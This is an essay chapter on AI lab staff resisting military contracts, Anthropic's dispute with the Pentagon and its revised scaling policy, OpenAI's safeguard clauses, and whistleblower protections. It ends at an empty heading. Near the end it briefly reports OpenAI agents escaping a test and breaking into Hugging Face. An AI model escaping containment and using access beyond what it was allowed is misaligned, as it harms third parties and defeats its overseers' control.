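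Turner replies that a company could support democratic governments and still choose which uses to sell its technology for, accepting missile defence, for example, but not automated targeting. He also objects to Hassabis's later statement that "nothing's changed about our principles". Google's new test was apparently whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms, and Turner argues that a principle has to rule something out in advance. He seems right about the text of Google's principles, but a company can still have a working ethics review without a list of banned projects, and Google did withdraw from bidding for a drone contract after such a review.

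The employees could do little about the change, because the principles gave them no contractual right to refuse anything. Some had nevertheless relied on the principles when accepting their jobs. One DeepMind employee recalled that "we really made a big deal about the principles, the red lines".

### The Pentagon agreement

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks for any lawful purpose. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified work.

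Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies. It also endorsed a consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Turner points out that the contract's wording, that the Pentagon "should not" do these things, is not binding. He also warns that "lawful" covers a lot, because legislators wrote the surveillance laws before AI could analyse data about millions of people.

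Google would probably not find out if the military used Gemini in a way the company disapproved of. Turner guesses that Gemini runs on servers inside a secure military facility with no connection to Google. The secrecy is reasonable from a military point of view, but it undermines the company's ethics review, because reviewers cannot weigh the benefits and harms of a use they never hear about.

Google has a democratic argument on its side. Legislators and courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and voters can remove the legislators but do not elect Google's executives or engineers. The argument is weaker where the law does not yet address what the technology can do. Google could also have accepted the contract and lobbied Congress for stricter rules, as Turner suggests.

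The 2018 principles might not have prevented the agreement. They prohibited weapons whose principal purpose was injury, and Gemini is a general-purpose model that also writes reports and summarises documents. A company lawyer could have argued that supplying it broke no promise. The pledge on autonomous weapons has the same problem, because its signatories promised not to "support" such weapons and nobody had defined support. The American Medical Association avoided much of this uncertainty by listing the acts that count as helping with an execution.

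### An attempt to stop it from inside

In January 2026, after federal immigration officers had killed two people, Turner began campaigning for Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. When he learned that the Pentagon was pressing AI companies for unrestricted use of their models, he worked instead to prevent an agreement on those terms.

He decided against organising a mass resignation because he thought Google would not care if 100 research engineers left but would care about losing a few people it could not replace. The best candidate was Dean, who had become Google's chief scientist and helped lead the Gemini project. Dean had publicly criticised the killings and signed the 2018 pledge.

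Turner also saw a problem with larger groups. If several senior people threatened to leave together, Pichai could offer some of them retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million. Once a few had accepted, the others would not know who was still committed, and none would expect to achieve anything by leaving alone. This is a Stag Hunt in which the company can pay to weaken people's confidence in each other. Relying on one person avoids the problem, but the plan then fails if that person says no.

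Turner tried to make it easier for Dean to act. In a day or two, he and a few friends got about 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division to sign a petition to Dean. Several senior employees privately indicated that they would oppose the deal if Dean did. In March, Dean and 18 people from DeepMind signed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner had recruited 8 of the 18.

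The New York Times reported that the brief added to some officials' doubts about Google, because it reminded them of Maven and that the company might back out again. Staff who object in public can thus make their employer a less attractive supplier even if managers ignore them, though in this case the doubts did not prevent the agreement.

Turner also spent vacation days writing a 25-page alternative contract framework, with advice from experts in military and surveillance law. It ruled out targeting without human control and the profiling of people who were not under specific suspicion. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, which sells to the military. The body could only advise, and could delay a contract for at most ten days, but Google would have to tell all its AI staff once a year if it had overruled the advice. Frimpong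 saw the same lack of power in AI companies' existing ethics teams, though the disclosure rule would have made this body's advice harder to hide.

When the two had lunch in March, Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead this body. Turner then messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. Their subordinates liked it but said an answer would take months. Turner never received the senior staff's assessment, and Google signed its own deal a few weeks later.

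Turner had meanwhile looked for help outside the company. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a membership body founded in 2024, was holding a conference in Paris in February when the Pentagon gave Anthropic two days to accept its terms. Its leading figure, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. By Turner's account, Russell agreed to seek a statement, and members backed one almost unanimously in a show of hands. The interim director promised a formal poll and encouraged people to join so that they could vote. Turner paid the $75 fee, but the poll never took place and the association issued no statement.

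One reason Turner heard was that Anthropic had already refused and so did not need the support. He found this unconvincing because Google did not sign for another two months. Russell did call the Pentagon's behaviour an "extortion racket" from the stage. This account comes only from Turner, and the association may have had good reasons for caution that he did not know about, such as the risk of angering a government that had just threatened to ruin a company. Still, the IEEE at least filed a brief in the BART engineers' case, on a narrow point of law. A professional association that cannot agree quickly on a statement is unlikely to be much help to a member who has to decide within days whether to refuse a task.

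Turner left Google on 9 June. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that such a threat would have produced at least one binding limit in the contract. He may be right, but Pichai might have refused to give way to such a threat. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework and that xAI would have supplied its model anyway. He had hoped that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might hold out together. A joint refusal would have been much more effective than one company's, but an agreement between competitors on what to sell could have exposed them to legal action under competition law.

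Dean left in August, and no public evidence links his departure to the Pentagon. At about the same time, Hassabis handed over daily control of DeepMind, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell around 5% on the news, according to Fortune's *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (2026). Investors evidently think a few individuals matter a great deal, as Turner had assumed.

In a shorter version of his account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), Turner concludes that society can't rely on ethical people to stand firm. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that a company can't quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation.

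### Sofia Liguori and the lifetime ban on criticism

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She posted news articles in internal channels instead. According to Breese, posts containing the word "genocide" disappeared because they violated a policy on aggressive language.

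Liguori stopped working when Google signed the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October 2026. Biddle (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to what Google was already doing, whereas the researchers who left other labs did so because they feared that AI might one day turn against humanity. In her resignation letter, she also criticised the AI race, calling the rush to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea".

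Other staff left over military work. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security at Google, said management had "lost its moral compass". In October the BBC spoke to several tech workers who had resigned or planned to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

Liguori defied her contract by speaking publicly. Many DeepMind employees had joined under a non-disparagement clause that barred them from criticising the company for life. She had been prepared to lose her job, but she told Breese that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Dozens of employees took part in an internal discussion of the clause. One said that even if Google could not enforce it, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people", as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*.

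In early November an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticised the company after leaving. Google had also removed it from new contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but researchers wanted it removed from existing ones too. They had good reason to ask, since Google had already withdrawn one promise about weapons, and a promise not to enforce the clause would protect them less than deleting it. By December Google was looking into amending the existing contracts, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

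The clause also matters for refusal, because regulators, journalists and future colleagues learn nothing from a researcher who declines a task and leaves silently.

Another DeepMind engineer has brought a legal claim that could show how far British law protects protest at work. He had handed out flyers about Google's work for Israel and urged colleagues to join a union. He says Google dismissed him, but the company concluded that he had resigned and disputes his account. He claims protection as a whistleblower and alleges discrimination against his belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*. British equality law protects some philosophical beliefs much as it protects religious ones. A ruling in his favour would help employees who speak up, but it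 would not settle whether they may refuse an assignment, because his case concerns flyers and emails.

### The union at DeepMind

In May 2026, DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition, which would let the CWU and another union, Unite, negotiate for staff in London. Only CWU members voted, so the result is weak evidence of what the rest of the office thought. The union wanted Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

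Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. John Chadfield, a CWU official, later said that management had left the talks to its human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a report by WIRED, quotes DeepMind's reply that it had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who did not.

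The unions would represent roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles according to WIRED, over 1,000 people according to the CWU, and 1,200 according to Steinhorn. As of 1 December, the ballot had not been held, and the organisers hoped more than half the office would vote.

A recent change in the law makes it easier for the unions to win. Until April 2026, a union needed a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40% of everyone it would represent. It now needs only a majority of the votes, according to the British government's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. If 600 of 1,200 staff voted, the unions would need 301 votes to win, down from 480 under the old rule. A narrow win on a low turnout would count legally, but Google would have less to fear from a union that most of its staff had not supported.

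### What a collective agreement could secure

A collective agreement is a contract between a union and an employer about working conditions. In Britain, courts do not usually enforce these agreements directly, but their terms can become part of each employee's contract, which courts do enforce.

If a manager asked a DeepMind engineer to adapt Gemini for choosing military targets, the engineer might feel obliged by the ACM code to decline, but Google never agreed to the code and could treat the refusal as misconduct. If the engineer's contract included a right to refuse, Google would breach it by punishing the refusal, and the union could help with the claim. The right would also cover colleagues who had never joined the ACM or the union. Google would have to negotiate any change to the right, whereas it removed its weapons pledge with a blog post.

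Winning the ballot would not by itself get the unions this clause. DeepMind says they may bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The company is probably right about the legal minimum, since those are the subjects British law obliges an employer to discuss after compulsory recognition. The two sides can agree to discuss more, but Google would need a reason to agree.

The threat of a strike could provide one. The staff Steinhorn interviewed said that DeepMind's researchers would be hard to replace, and that the company worries enough about losing them that it has had no layoffs in years. But employees told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had weakened their position since Maven. British law gives more protection to strikes about workers' own duties than to mainly political strikes, which favours some of the union's demands over others. The assessments in the table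 are estimates, because no AI lab has yet negotiated such terms.

| Demand | What staff would gain if Google agreed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse projects on ethical grounds | A contractual right that each employee could use | Defining which projects and tasks it covers |
| Independent ethics body | Review by people outside the management chain | Google may limit the body to giving advice |
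| Restored pledge on weapons and surveillance | A promise that Google could not drop alone | One employee may be unable to enforce a company-wide policy |
| An end to US and Israeli military contracts | The result that many organisers want most | Google can call it a business decision, and a strike over it might be unlawful |

The right to refuse is probably the most realistic of these, because Google would give up the least by granting it, but that also limits its effect. DeepMind has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe, so Google could move a refused task to staff whom the London agreement doesn't cover. The engineer could follow their conscience and keep their salary, but the Pentagon would still get its model.

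### Beyond one firm

The organisers hope that staff at the British offices of OpenAI and Anthropic will follow their example. A third union, Prospect, reached an agreement in November that lets it recruit in Google's UK offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) describes it as the union's latest success with a large technology company. The agreement falls well short of a contract, but a union can make the same demand at several labs, while a company's principles apply only to that company.

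Most work on leading models happens in the United States, where only 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union and many own shares in their employers. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Americans in the field seemed more worried about AI threatening humanity than about military contracts, and that this worry might lead them to organise, which competition law would allow.

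In April 2018, 50 researchers who did not share an employer promised to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. Belfield cites the boycott as an example of organising within the AI community, and it is close to what a professional code is meant to make possible. But Google depends less on outside researchers than a university does, because it mainly needs customers and its own staff. Six other AI companies had also signed similar agreements with the Pentagon by May 2026, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026).

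DeepMind's organisers also think they have limited time to form a union before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. AI systems already write much of the code at leading labs. If a researcher refuses a task, a manager who can give it to an AI agent doesn't need to find a willing colleague.

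## Anthropic's limits on military use and its safety policy in 2026

Anthropic's leaders chose to restrict the military use of its AI, whereas Google's staff tried for years to make their employer do so. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic lift the last two restrictions, and its leaders refused. In the same week they dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if the company's safeguards fell behind, partly because competitors might keep training theirs.

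### Two uses that Anthropic ruled out

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could enforce these limits only by contract, because it could not see the military's prompts or shut down a model after delivering it.

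In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each limit. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make it more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a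 detailed picture of anyone's life.

An engineer could support the first reason with the ACM code's rule on systems with unpredictable risks. The rule fits an unreliable weapon well, and a model's developer is well placed to judge its reliability. The second reason is more political. Anthropic knows what its model can do with personal data, but it has no special authority to decide how far surveillance law should go.

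A Pentagon spokesman said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. Anthropic and the Pentagon therefore disagreed mainly about who should have the final say. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

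Anthropic denied wanting any role in operational decisions. But Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled a meeting in December 2025 at which the company's leaders said the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic had apparently offered exceptions to be more flexible. Having to make that call in the middle of an operation could be worse for a commander than a fixed rule. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued similarly for the government, citing the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful uses of it.

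### What the refusal cost

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk if it did not accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He said one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the other treated Claude as essential to it.

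On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred the military's contractors and suppliers from any commercial activity with the company.

In 2010, Congress created the power to exclude supply-chain risks because it feared attacks on military computer systems. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. According to Amodei, no American company had received the supply-chain risk label before. The label's legal effect is narrower than Hegseth announced. It can keep a supplier out of national security systems, but it does not stop a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated work.

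The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing at least half of its revenue from defence-related clients and several billion dollars in total 2026 revenue. A court order on 26 March limited the immediate damage.

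In Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's condition for cooperation, *b* is the payoff to a lab that is careful when its rival is not. Losing a contract lowers *b*. The designation threatened to lower it much further, and it showed other labs that by refusing they could lose more than the business they turned down.

### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts.

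| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The orders of 27 February and a designation under a military procurement law | A designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on almost all claims, 27 August | For the government, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Main reason | The government had punished the company for its speech | The secretary had acted within his authority |
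| Next step | Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael then complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo justifying the designation. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

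Michael's memo had also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no technical means of doing so, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the government should have let the company respond before penalising it.

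Lin's ruling protects a company from punishment for criticising a government customer, but she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington gave much more weight to the government's judgment. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. In September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the secretary's responsibilities included balancing the risks of new technology. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

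Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling lets officials exclude a contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for using a dictionary to settle key points when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The criticism seems sound, because a supplier that states its limits before signing a contract gives the military a chance to go elsewhere, which a saboteur would not do.

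The designation under the second law was still in force in November. The government says Lin's decision doesn't affect it because the two designations rest on different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

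### The rivals' contracts and their employees' support

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a message to staff that leaked. He later apologised for the message. Google signed an "any lawful purpose" agreement in late April, and by May xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

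Some employees of these companies publicly took Anthropic's side. In March, 38 people from major AI companies filed a friend-of-the-court brief in the California case. They argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people best able to understand how AI could be misused. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed briefs in the Washington case in March and April.

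In these briefs, AI researchers defended a competitor's right to object even though their own employers stood to gain from its exclusion, much as members of a profession might. But they did not promise to refuse the work themselves, which Michael Davis's theory of codes would require. Anthropic's supporters at OpenAI could not stop their employer from supplying the Pentagon.

### Did the refusal restrain the military?

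Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers to choose from. If three other labs could do the work, and each independently had an even chance of refusing, the chance that all three would refuse would be 12.5%. The actual chance was probably lower, because each lab had seen what happened to Anthropic.

Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider without disrupting military operations. The offer was considerate towards soldiers who relied on Claude, but it made Anthropic's refusal easier to work around. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to replace Claude, whereas nobody could have replaced Robert Lund overnight.

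However, the government still found Anthropic hard to replace entirely. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. The White House discussed working with Anthropic on the model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. A lab whose model is clearly better than the alternatives has more power to set conditions, which is one reason a careful lab might want to stay ahead.

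So the refusal seems mainly to have changed which companies supplied the military. It may also have influenced what rivals asked for in their contracts, but that is hard to judge without the full texts. The Pentagon denied wanting the two prohibited uses, but outsiders can't easily check how it uses AI on classified networks, so the denial doesn't settle whether the limits would have made a difference.

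### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would require. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with these requirements. The 2024 version kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

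On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic replaced this commitment with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe as a result. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

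Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the change. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might not be able to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report which found that the highest level of protection against theft was "currently not possible".

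But a promise to pause matters only when safeguards aren't ready, so the difficulty of building them is a weak reason to drop the promise unless competitors would use the delay to get ahead. Anthropic's case therefore depends mostly on competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, makes the same argument.

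The argument is reasonable, but in Gan's model even one lab's restraint reduced the risk somewhat. To conclude that a unilateral pause would make the world less safe, Anthropic has to assume that it is more careful than the labs that would overtake it, and that losing its safety research and influence would matter a lot. People at other labs can make the same assumptions about their own employers.

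Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing the company to develop filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Abandoning the promise could discourage other labs from making similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" He also reported that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments.

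### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its competitors' behaviour. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of a leading research team.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead in developing such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone |
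| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic can still choose to stop, and in November 2026 it delayed training its next model.

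The second commitment resembles the choice in a Stag Hunt, but the necessary confidence is harder to reach with several rivals. If Anthropic had three competitors and were 80% sure that each one was careful, independently of the others, it would be only 51% sure that all three were. The policy requires "strong evidence" about all of them, so one secretive lab could prevent the commitment from ever applying.

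Two days after publishing this policy, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, although it knew that other companies could supply the military. In the policy, it had accepted the argument that others would go ahead if it held back, but it rejected that argument for military use. These positions can be consistent. A company can keep out of mass surveillance whatever its rivals do, just as a doctor can stay away from an execution that another doctor attends. A pause, however, is meant to lower the risk to everyone, so its value depends on how the other labs respond. Anthropic was probably also influenced by the risk that falling behind in the race could threaten the whole company.

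The revision also affects researchers who think the company is moving too fast. Under the old policy, they could point out that Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Employees can still report breaches of the new policy, anonymously if they wish, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. But if the race is close, training a model without the recommended safeguards is no longer necessarily a breach.

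### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own safeguards partly dependent on competitors. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model with High capabilities needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A section on "marginal risk" covers the possibility that another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", on three conditions:

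- it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI argues in its defence that a rival's careless release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. This is persuasive for some kinds of misuse, because blocking a terrorist's request prevents less harm if another company's model will already help. It is less persuasive when the model itself might cause the disaster. If each poorly controlled model independently has a 1% chance of causing one, five such models create a risk of about 4.9%, though each developer after the first could say it had added only about one percentage point.

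The third condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its standard all the way to its rival's, but allows it to go most of the way. If other labs had the same clause, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them. The first condition is supposed to prevent this, but its strength depends on how OpenAI interprets "meaningfully". OpenAI's leaders make such decisions with advice from an internal safety group, and the board can reverse them.

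Anthropic's 2026 policy has a stricter procedure for a similar argument. If the company relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the danger from other labs, it must explain how its safeguards compare with those labs' safeguards. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the assessment. Both would still depend largely on what Anthropic knew about its competitors. Anthropic concluded that the best solution was probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of every leading developer.

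## OpenAI's staff and the right to warn outsiders

Third parties can judge a lab's safety only if the people who work there are free to talk to them. Professional codes call for members to report danger, and the ACM's code says this may mean blowing the whistle if leaders do nothing. OpenAI's researchers have twice been in public disputes over what they may tell outsiders. The first, in 2024, was about the agreements they had to sign when they left, and the second, in October 2026, was about whether three of them had mishandled sensitive information.

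### Shares in exchange for silence

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. *OpenAI Exodus* quotes him as saying he left after "losing confidence" that the company would behave responsibly around the time AI matched human abilities. OpenAI asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. The company paid its staff partly in a form of shares, and his had vested, which normally means an employee keeps them after leaving. But under the exit agreements, which Vox revealed that May, departing staff who refused to sign within 60 days could lose their vested shares. Those who signed could not tell anyone that the agreement existed.

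Kokotajlo refused, risking nearly $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). When other former employees said nothing, outsiders could not tell whether they had no concerns or had given up the right to voice them.

After the Vox report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. The threat of losing shares could still have deterred criticism without being carried out. OpenAI then released most former employees from their promise not to criticize the company. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to media coverage and note that the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. Two years later, staff at Google DeepMind were still fighting a similar lifetime ban on criticism.

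### The four demands of June 2024

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* reprinted. Eleven of the 13 had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six did not give their names. They argued that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

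1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay
2. to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
3. to let staff raise concerns openly with those bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising them have failed.

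The fourth demand was the hardest for a company to accept because it meant tolerating some leaks. The signatories agreed that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but they did not say who would decide whether that process had failed. A researcher who is sure of a danger will probably think the process has failed whenever the company disagrees. The ACM code is stricter and lets members disclose confidential evidence only to the appropriate authorities.

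Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories called their employer reckless without giving many details. The complaint was fair, but the agreements the signatories were protesting forbade them to give such details.

Another OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave his side of a related dispute at about the same time. The company had fired him that spring over an alleged leak. He said that he had sent a safety planning document to three outside researchers for feedback after removing the sensitive parts, and that colleagues often did the same. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this account in *OpenAI #8*. The researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 later defended themselves in much the same way.

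### What California protects

California's legislature passed the first American law written for such cases, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Its whistleblower rules have three main limits.

The protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Someone on a safety team would normally qualify, but an engineer who discovers a danger while speeding up a training run probably would not.

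The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken this law, for example by ignoring its published safety framework, or that the developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Finally, the employee may report only to certain people, who do not include journalists, rival labs or outside evaluators. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, internal compliance officers and managers with authority over the employee.

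Within these limits the law is fairly strong. A lab cannot use a contract to block a protected report, so an agreement like OpenAI's 2024 agreement could not lawfully stop a safety employee from contacting the attorney general. Large developers must also let covered staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they must send monthly updates on any investigation to the person who raised the concern and regular summaries to the company's directors. Even Luskin (2025), who criticizes the law's whistleblower protections in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure reporting channel.

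California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, but it protects them only when they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

Sayidali and colleagues test the existing rules with a real incident. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The break-in killed nobody, so an employee who foresaw it and warned the authorities could have relied on SB 53 only if they had good reason to expect something far worse, or evidence that OpenAI was breaching its own framework. Agents that can break into one company might be able to break into a hospital, so an employee's claim to have expected something far worse would not be absurd, but they could lose their job if a judge disagreed.

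### New York, Europe and the bill in Congress

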